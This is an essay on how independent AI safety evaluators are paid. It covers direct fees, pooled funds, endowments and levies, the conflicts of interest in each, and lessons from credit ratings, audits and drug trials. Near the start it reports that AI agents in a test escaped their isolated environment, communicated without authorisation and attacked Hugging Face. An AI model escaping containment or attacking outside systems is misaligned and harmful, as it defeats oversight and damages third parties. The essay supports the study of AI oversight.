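# Paying for independent AI safety evaluation through trust funds and endowments

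## Outside evaluators of AI and how they are paid now

In a third-party evaluation of AI, an organisation that the developer does not own or govern tests an AI system or checks the developer's safety practices. The developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of the evaluators are small nonprofits, but there are also some startups, a few consulting firms and a handful of government institutes. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Some look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. Others mainly examine the company's precautions rather than the model.

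Developers have the money to pay for independent evaluation, but the evaluators are there to check the developers' own claims. Donors have funded most of the nonprofit evaluators so far, but they can stop giving. A trust fund or endowment would be another option. Contributors would set aside capital once, and a body run by neither them nor the developers would control it and pay evaluators each year. Few such funds exist for AI.

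### One evaluation, from access to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on long tasks with little supervision escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. They found an unauthorised way to communicate with each other and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* OpenAI then brought in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

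OpenAI decided how much time the investigators got. The fullest account, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is critical, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. There was far more material than three people could read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, published on 26 August, they admitted that such agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR said it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work (CNBC, 2026).

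In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputed this account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but the episode shows how much evaluators depend on the willingness of a developer's staff to talk to them.

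METR's visit was an emergency, but for a planned evaluation the two sides write down the terms first. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such agreement in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending staff into OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to examine the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each person. The staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the raw "chain of thought", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disputes go first to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

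Transluce writes the final report and keeps editorial control, but OpenAI sees the text before release and can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce may not publish anything about the internal-only models. The board committee gets the unredacted version. Transluce receives no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. METR used a similar arrangement for a May 2026 report on the risks of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence went into the public one, but had no say over the rest.

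### In-house tests and formal audits

Developers run many of their own tests and summarise them in a "system card", the report published with a new model. Outsiders bring specialised knowledge and think of different ways to probe a system, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Outsiders also have no product to launch, but they usually lack time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, had already reduced the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model when it got four business days of pre-release access instead of the agreed five. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

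Timing is also a problem. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could never have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This concern has led to demand for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with access close to that of senior employees. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, hopes to do this work itself and so has an interest in the argument, but the point about timing holds regardless.

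A formal audit is stricter than either kind of test. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules set by someone else, then signs an opinion that investors and lenders can rely on. AI has no such settled rules. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to help write them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the four "AI Assurance Levels" that he and more than 30 co-authors proposed. Level 1 is some third-party testing with limited access, which is roughly what happens today. Level 4 would be reliable enough for states to base a treaty on.

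An evaluation can provide higher assurance without making more of its results public. AVERI later tested Google's Gemini under a double-blind design, in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report, and the public never got a safety score. Whoever pays for an evaluation therefore has to decide whether they are buying a private service for the developer or a finding that others can read.

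### Four ways to pay

In the simplest arrangement, the developer picks an evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would fund the work itself because the matter was urgent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the two companies already ran a joint business group to sell Anthropic's products. Under this arrangement, the developer can also decline to hire the evaluator again. Anthropic did not present the arrangement as a model. It wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that it thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long run.

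In a pooled fund, several payers give money to a separate body, which chooses and pays the evaluators. Some or all of the payers could be AI developers. As long as the companies do not control that body, no single displeased company can end an evaluator's income.

An endowment is invested capital whose returns pay for an activity over many years. The capital is called the corpus, and the share of it that managers spend each year is the payout rate. A $100 million corpus with a 4% payout rate would give evaluators $4 million a year, and the corpus would not shrink if the investments did well enough. A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold assets for a stated purpose or for named beneficiaries and must by law use them accordingly. Trustees or the directors of a foundation may manage an endowment, and a trust can also hold money that its trustees plan to spend within five years.

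Public money also pays for some evaluations. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, and in May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release (CGTN, 2026). Public funding means the developer doesn't pay for the evaluation, but it doesn't by itself stop the developer from deciding whether to release the model. Hashim criticizes this in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* because he thinks no developer should judge whether its own model is safe to release.

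Most nonprofit evaluators fit none of the four neatly. They usually raise their own grants and gifts and spend the money as it comes in. When an evaluator works in a developer's offices without charging a fee, as Transluce is doing, its donors are in effect paying for the developer's evaluation. Donors could instead give to a separate body that would hold the money in a pooled fund or an endowment and pay evaluators from it.

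### The money there is

METR is the best-documented case. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its US tax filing, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. CNBC presented the two figures together. METR's funding has surely grown, but donors may pay the commitments over several years, so the total isn't directly comparable to one year's receipts. If the $71 million were an endowment with a 4% payout rate, it would yield about $2.8 million a year. Replacing METR's 2024 contributions at that rate would take an endowment of $340 million.

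METR states on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and "tokens", that is, free use of them. METR's fundraising appeal, *FYI*, adds that individual employees of developers may donate, except senior decision-makers, and that such gifts must stay below half of METR's funding. METR has disclosed, in a statement quoted by NPR, that free use of products and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. METR's own list of assessments supports this, since 19 of its 22 entries up to September 2026 are partnerships with a developer. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen series), which METR could assess without permission because anyone can download their weights.

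METR is now short of staff as well as money. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. The people it wants could instead work at a developer, where pay is "skyrocketing", according to the appeal.

AVERI's accounts give some idea of what such people cost. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years, or roughly $460,000 per person per year with all costs included. At the time, AVERI described itself as a think tank that did not mean to conduct audits. Its funders included the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, the policy nonprofit Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer. Current and former employees of AI developers, but no executives, had also donated.

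Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, to measure how models perform at the work of particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew during the year from eight employees to about 30. Unlike donors, its investors will want a return, which the company has to earn from customers, so the round is not evidence that anyone has set aside $40 million for checking developers' safety claims.

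*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives a wider picture than these three organisations. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from leading developers, 519 in all, and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations in-house, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside organisations recur from one developer to the next, and some of them get money from the developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports them. The paper found that funding was significantly more concentrated than a random allocation would produce.

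That is the best evidence so far that the field depends on few payers, and the paper's title rightly calls it a preliminary mapping. It covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so undisclosed payments could make funding more or less concentrated than it appears. Developers write the system cards and choose what to cite, so the count misses any outside report that no card mentions. It also gives a four-day check the same weight as a months-long investigation. These figures don't show whether concentrated funding changes what evaluators find.

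### Why demand rose in autumn 2026

The Hugging Face attack and a series of similar disclosures turned a specialist concern into a political one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". Neither had said who would pay the nonprofit evaluators, and Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and others in which the evaluators would use their own funds.

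On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

1. The evaluator is independent. No developer owns or governs it, it has no other significant business with the developer, and no payment depends on what it finds.
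2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. The evaluator is open about its methods, findings and access, can speak to the company's board without a filter, and can publish after a redaction process with a time limit and narrow grounds.
4. The developer cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions. The signatories want protection from lawsuits here, and "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded even in these cases".
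5. The evaluator has access equivalent to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees.

The first condition allows a developer to pay an evaluator directly, so long as the sum does not vary with the result. The fourth is much harder to meet with a direct fee, because a fixed fee for this year's evaluation does not guarantee funding for next year's. That requires a longer commitment, which a pooled fund or an endowment could provide. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture already looks doubtful under the first condition, given their joint business group. Many signatories run evaluation organisations, including Transluce, Vals AI and AVERI, and would benefit from secure funding, so they are not neutral about the fourth condition, though that doesn't make it wrong.

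Eleven days later, on 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) met at the White House and signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", wording that makes the two roles interchangeable. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Assurance firms saw both a market and a weakness in it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance.

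OpenAI acted on the accord in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's commitment of six people for four months is the largest anyone has announced in staff time, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Critics replied that this was far less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to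 deepen the relationships. The facts support the critics, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The four also do different kinds of work. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, but he still welcomed the programme because OpenAI was doing all of it voluntarily.

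Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published a list of milestones for the accord, which Reuters quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The word "hire" suggests that each company will pay its auditor directly, and four weeks leaves hardly any time to arrange another way of paying.

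Legislators are moving more slowly. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would license "independent verification organisations" to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Fathom, which devised the scheme, wants the licences because evaluators who depend on developers' fees might otherwise start approving everything they review. In September California's governor signed two related bills. One establishes a framework for such organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires third-party audits from 2028. NPR overlooked it when reporting in September that no law anywhere required third-party evaluation. There is about a year left to set up a way of paying for the Illinois audits other than direct fees.

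## How a payer can influence an evaluation

A developer that pays for its own evaluation rarely has to ask for a favorable report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all outside assessors compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. That last rule prevents the crudest kind of influence, a bonus for favorable results. But the developer still decides whom to hire, what they may examine and whether to rehire them, and an evaluator can guess which findings would please it.

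### From the choice of evaluator to the staff's next job

A developer can approach several evaluators and hire the one whose methods it likes best, which accountants call opinion shopping. This can influence evaluations even if no evaluator changes a finding, because stricter evaluators get less business and the others learn to be accommodating. Outsiders see only the evaluator named in the announcement, not those the developer passed over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the four AI Assurance Levels, recommends standard terms of engagement to make opinion shopping harder.

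Once hired, an evaluator may worry that an unfavourable report will lose it next year's contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in that position would ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" This worry can arise without any threat from the developer. If the contract ends, the developer can cite its budget or a change of priorities, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the real reason. They also can't tell how much the evaluator had to lose unless it publishes each client's share of its income.

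A developer can also limit an evaluation to a question too narrow to cause trouble, while leaving the evaluator free in how it answers. METR published a proposal in October 2026 for assessing the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's agents. OpenAI's agreement with METR the following month covers less, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote highlighted by Mother Jones. The first assessment concerns a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes. Outsiders can tell that the agreement covers less than METR wanted only because METR had published its proposal.

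Some limits on scope have practical reasons. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran costly experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations other than the large developers have the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. The review was a useful check, but it relied on experiments run by OpenAI's own staff.

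Control over access can also influence an evaluation. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Any of these can be a real obstacle, but an outsider can't tell when one is being used as an excuse. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason not to complain too loudly about such limits. Apollo did negotiate the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency", so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

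A developer's last chance to shape a report comes just before publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Judging by these excerpts, an evaluator whose report OpenAI had blocked could not easily say so or show anyone the clause. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would still be using the model. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists several published after such a review, including METR's report on GPT-5.

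A payer can also influence an evaluation by delaying its publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But if the fix isn't finished until after the launch, the finding comes out too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

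Apollo's terms of November 2026 are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter, as Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

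A payer can also influence an evaluation through the evaluator's staff. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. A damaging report could cost its author money, even if the evaluator itself takes no fee. An employee who hopes to work for a developer next year has a similar reason to be lenient. Outsiders can see a job move after it happens, but shareholdings stay hidden unless someone discloses them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction.

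A developer can even try to buy the evaluator. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but the owners of any for-profit evaluator now know that a good relationship with a developer might lead to a sale worth billions.

### When a soft report pays

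Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can write either a frank report or a soft one that plays the problem down. Let F be the value of its future work with this client, and d the fall in the chance of getting that work after a frank report. Frankness then has an expected cost of d × F. The danger of a soft report is that someone finds out. Let p be the chance of exposure and L the loss that follows, so that softness has an expected cost of p × L. An evaluator that cared only about its income would write the soft report whenever

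d × F > p × L

Suppose an evaluator's future work for all its clients is worth $10 million. A frank report lowers the chance that the client renews by 50 percentage points. A soft report has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator the full $10 million plus $3 million in damages. The expected cost of a soft report is therefore $1.3 million, whoever the client is.

If the evaluator's $10 million of future business is split equally among ten clients, each client is worth $1 million and a frank report on one of them costs the evaluator $0.5 million, which is less than a soft report would cost. If one client accounts for $8 million of the total, a frank report on that client costs $4 million, and a soft report is much cheaper. The soft report becomes the cheaper choice once a single client provides more than 26% of the evaluator's future business.

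| Evaluator's situation | Expected cost of a frank report | Expected cost of a soft report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal clients pay direct fees | $0.5 million | $1.3 million | Frank |
| One client provides $8 million of the $10 million | $4 million | $1.3 million | Soft |
| A fund pays the $8 million, but only for evaluations that take place, and the developer can refuse entry | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | Soft |
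| A fund pays the $8 million even if the developer refuses entry | $0 | $1.3 million | Frank |

The last two rows replace the dominant client with a fund that the developer does not control. The developer can no longer end the evaluator's contract, but it can still deny the evaluator access to its model. If a frank report raises the chance of that by 20 percentage points, and the fund pays only for completed work, the evaluator's expected loss is 20% of $8 million, or $1.6 million, which is still enough to favour the soft report. The fund solves the problem only if it keeps paying an evaluator that has been denied access, for example to test the public version of the model or to work on another company's model.

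Exposure and liability could also keep the evaluator honest. If the dominant client pays directly, the chance of exposure would have to rise from 10% to about 31%, or the damages from $3 million to $30 million, before being frank became cheaper for the evaluator. Exposure might come through an accident or a court case. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", with the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such lawsuits can expose old evaluation reports.

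These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Many people at nonprofit evaluators could earn more at a developer, so they care about something besides income. But an evaluator can sincerely read an ambiguous result in a client's favour without weighing what they could gain or lose, and fear of exposure doesn't prevent that.

### Evidence from ratings, audits and drug trials

Credit ratings come closest to a test of what happens when the payer changes. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's.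 Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from giving a higher grade. The higher grades weren't necessarily wrong, but this pattern is hard to explain without the fees.

Rating agencies seem to have been especially generous to large clients during the housing boom. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that among American mortgage-backed securities issued from 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers later lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. Investors had demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities from the start, apparently because they suspected the ratings were inflated.

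Covitz and Harrison (2003), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, reached the opposite conclusion about corporate bonds. They reasoned that if agencies held back bad news to please issuers, bond prices would fall long before the downgrade, particularly for the issuers that mattered most to the agencies. They examined about 2,000 rating changes and found no sign of this. They believed the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

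Both findings can be right. Corporate bonds have many issuers, and everyone can see when one defaults, so F is small and p is large. Mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few big issuers brought in much of the work. AI evaluation looks more like the mortgage case, because there are only a few developers and it may take years to find out that a report missed something.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses that Andersen had not reported, and Andersen collapsed the next year. Enron was a very large client for Andersen's Houston office and for the partner in charge of the account. The simple model would still have predicted a frank audit, because the $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. An evaluator's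 income can therefore look diversified even when the team that writes the report depends on a single developer.

Research on auditing gives mixed evidence that such incentives bias findings in management's favour, although Koivula and Tlaie write that it shows a systematic bias. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used fee disclosures from 3,074 company filings in 2001. Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulated profits, such as earnings that just reached analysts' forecasts. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress, where the auditor must decide whether to warn that the company may not survive. They found no significant link between fees and warnings. In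 *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) even found that the big audit firms treated the larger clients of a local office more strictly.

The usual explanation for these results is that auditors fear lawsuits and a ruined reputation. When a large client collapses, the claims against its auditor are large, so L grows with F. AI evaluators don't yet face the same pressure, because courts have no settled rules for judging whether their reports are negligent.

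Medicine has much more data. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. This review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found that sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and favourable conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies may also choose to sponsor studies of products that are more likely to work, which would explain part of the gap.

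The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors who got which treatment. These checks would miss a sponsor that compared its drug with a weak rival, or an AI developer that chose an easy question and then let the evaluator answer it rigorously.

Most of this evidence is observational. The main exception is a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. No comparable study exists for AI, so the size of any such bias in AI evaluation is unknown.

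### What outside money leaves in the developer's hands

When a fund selects and pays evaluators, the developer can no longer influence them by choosing who does the work or offering the prospect of more. The fund can also use its contracts to set rules on evaluators' shareholdings and later jobs. But the developer still controls the models, records and staff. Except where the law provides otherwise, the evaluator still needs the developer's consent for the scope of the evaluation, access and the publication of any confidential material.

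The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI concerned this second kind of dependence. METR had taken no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, so a fund that paid METR would not have changed the dispute. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed Tomek Korbak's account in full. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. He said the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only orally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. His colleague Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

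The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had access to an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed that access for her work and had since failed to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI maintains that all three broke its information rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, and it spoke of a "significant breach of trust". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. No published evidence settles the matter.

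In a joint letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and keep its safety researchers in open contact with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI would have said so in any case. He proposed an early test based on another of the letter's requests, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

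That request makes sense whichever account of the dismissals is true. If employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, the careful ones will say little, and Balesni reported that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. He and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it named METR as one of its four assessors in November. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list.

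### When the government pays

A government that pays for evaluations has interests of its own. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has come under several forms of pressure in 2026. In April, its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job for only days when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

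By June, officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, though the centre kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The government later renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. A month later, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two unnamed former officials as saying that the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally. The centre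 still had no permanent director, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a finding. The reports do describe control over who leads the centre and what it publishes, and a developer that wanted to influence an evaluator would want similar control. However, at least one developer, OpenAI, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

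Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped. It could ask because the centre had published before. Nobody would have noticed if a new evaluator had never published anything. To fund evaluators without this kind of control, a government would have to give the money to a body it doesn't run and leave publication decisions to that body.

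## Money from AI developers: pooled contributions, fees and levies

Developers could pay for independent evaluation through a pooled fund instead of hiring their own evaluators. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a common institution with both developers and evaluators as members. Later authors have focused more on funding, and they disagree mainly about whether companies should be allowed to refuse to pay.

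### From the formula to the payment

A pooled fund first has to define who pays, for example every company that has trained a model above some level of capability. It then needs a formula for each company's share. One option is to fix a rate, r, and charge each company r × x, where x is some measure of its size, such as its revenue from AI. The other is to fix the fund's budget, B, and divide the bill in proportion, so that company i pays

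B × xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

If companies pay a levy at a fixed rate, the fund's income falls whenever the industry shrinks. Dividing a fixed budget among them keeps the income steady, but if one company shrinks the others pay more, and somebody needs the authority to set the budget.

Each company reports its figure, ideally one that its financial auditor has already checked, and the fund sends an invoice. Once a company has paid, it must have no say over the money, so the contribution agreement should rule out refunds, vetoes over grants and conditions about which evaluator gets paid. Gifts of shares would make it harder to end the company's influence, because a damaging report could lower the value of the fund's own holdings. Under such an agreement, a company that dislikes a report has nothing to withhold until the next invoice. It can refuse to pay that invoice if the scheme is voluntary,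 but not if the scheme is a levy, which is compulsory for every company the formula covers.

### What to charge for

Suppose a fund needs $100 million a year from three invented developers. A cloud company that owns its data centres has $30 billion of AI revenue and $160 billion of capital spending on AI equipment and buildings, and releases 12 models a year. An AI specialist that rents most of its computers has $60 billion of revenue and $36 billion of capital spending, and releases four models. A smaller developer has $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of capital spending, and also releases four models. The cloud company and the specialist each use 45% of the three companies' training compute (the calculation used to train their models), and the smaller developer uses 10%.

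| Basis of the charge | Cloud company | AI specialist | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal subscription | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| AI revenue | $30 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| AI capital spending | $80 million | $18 million | $2 million |
| Training compute | $45 million | $45 million | $10 million |
| Charge per model | $60 million | $20 million | $20 million |

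An equal subscription is hard to game because there is no figure to manipulate, although two companies could try to join as one through a joint venture. It is hardest on the smaller developer, which pays six times the share of its revenue that the specialist pays. The subscription stays the same in a downturn, so the weakest company will probably leave first and the others will have to cover its subscription.

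Charging by revenue puts most of the cost on the companies that sell the most AI, which can usually afford it. Revenue is also a fairly steady base because it tends to fall more slowly than investment in a downturn. Auditors already check total revenue, but deciding how much of it comes from AI takes judgement. Google earns money from AI inside its search engine and Microsoft inside its office software, and either could lower its charge by assigning more of that revenue to the ordinary product. A company that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold access to it would pay nothing.

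A levy on capital spending, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, would fall mostly on whoever owns the data centres, even if a tenant trains the models there. A developer could reduce what it owes by renting computers or by moving a data centre into a separate company that it only partly owns. Companies also cut investment quickly when sales disappoint, so at a fixed rate the fund could lose half its income in a year while the models already in use still needed testing.

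Training compute is more closely tied to the need for evaluators, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models, and the companies that train them would pay most. But developers often keep the amount secret, and it doesn't appear in their accounts. A developer could also reduce its training compute by training a new model on the answers of an existing one, or by having the model do more of its calculation after release. Chips get cheaper every year, so a fixed charge per unit of compute would need constant revision. In a downturn, companies would postpone their largest runs, and the fund's income would fall.

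Developers that release often would pay the most under a per-model charge. They could avoid it by calling a new model an update or by keeping it for internal use. Keeping it internal would be a bad outcome, because the Hugging Face attack came from agents being tested inside OpenAI. Fewer releases in a downturn would bring in less income, but there would also be less release testing to pay for. The charge is a poor way to fund embedded evaluators because they also work between releases.

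The least bad choice is probably to set a fixed budget and split it among developers in proportion to their AI revenue, with a minimum payment for any developer whose models pass a capability threshold. With the minimum, a company that has a dangerous model but no sales would also pay. Someone would still have to decide how much of Google's search revenue counts as AI revenue.

### Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05%

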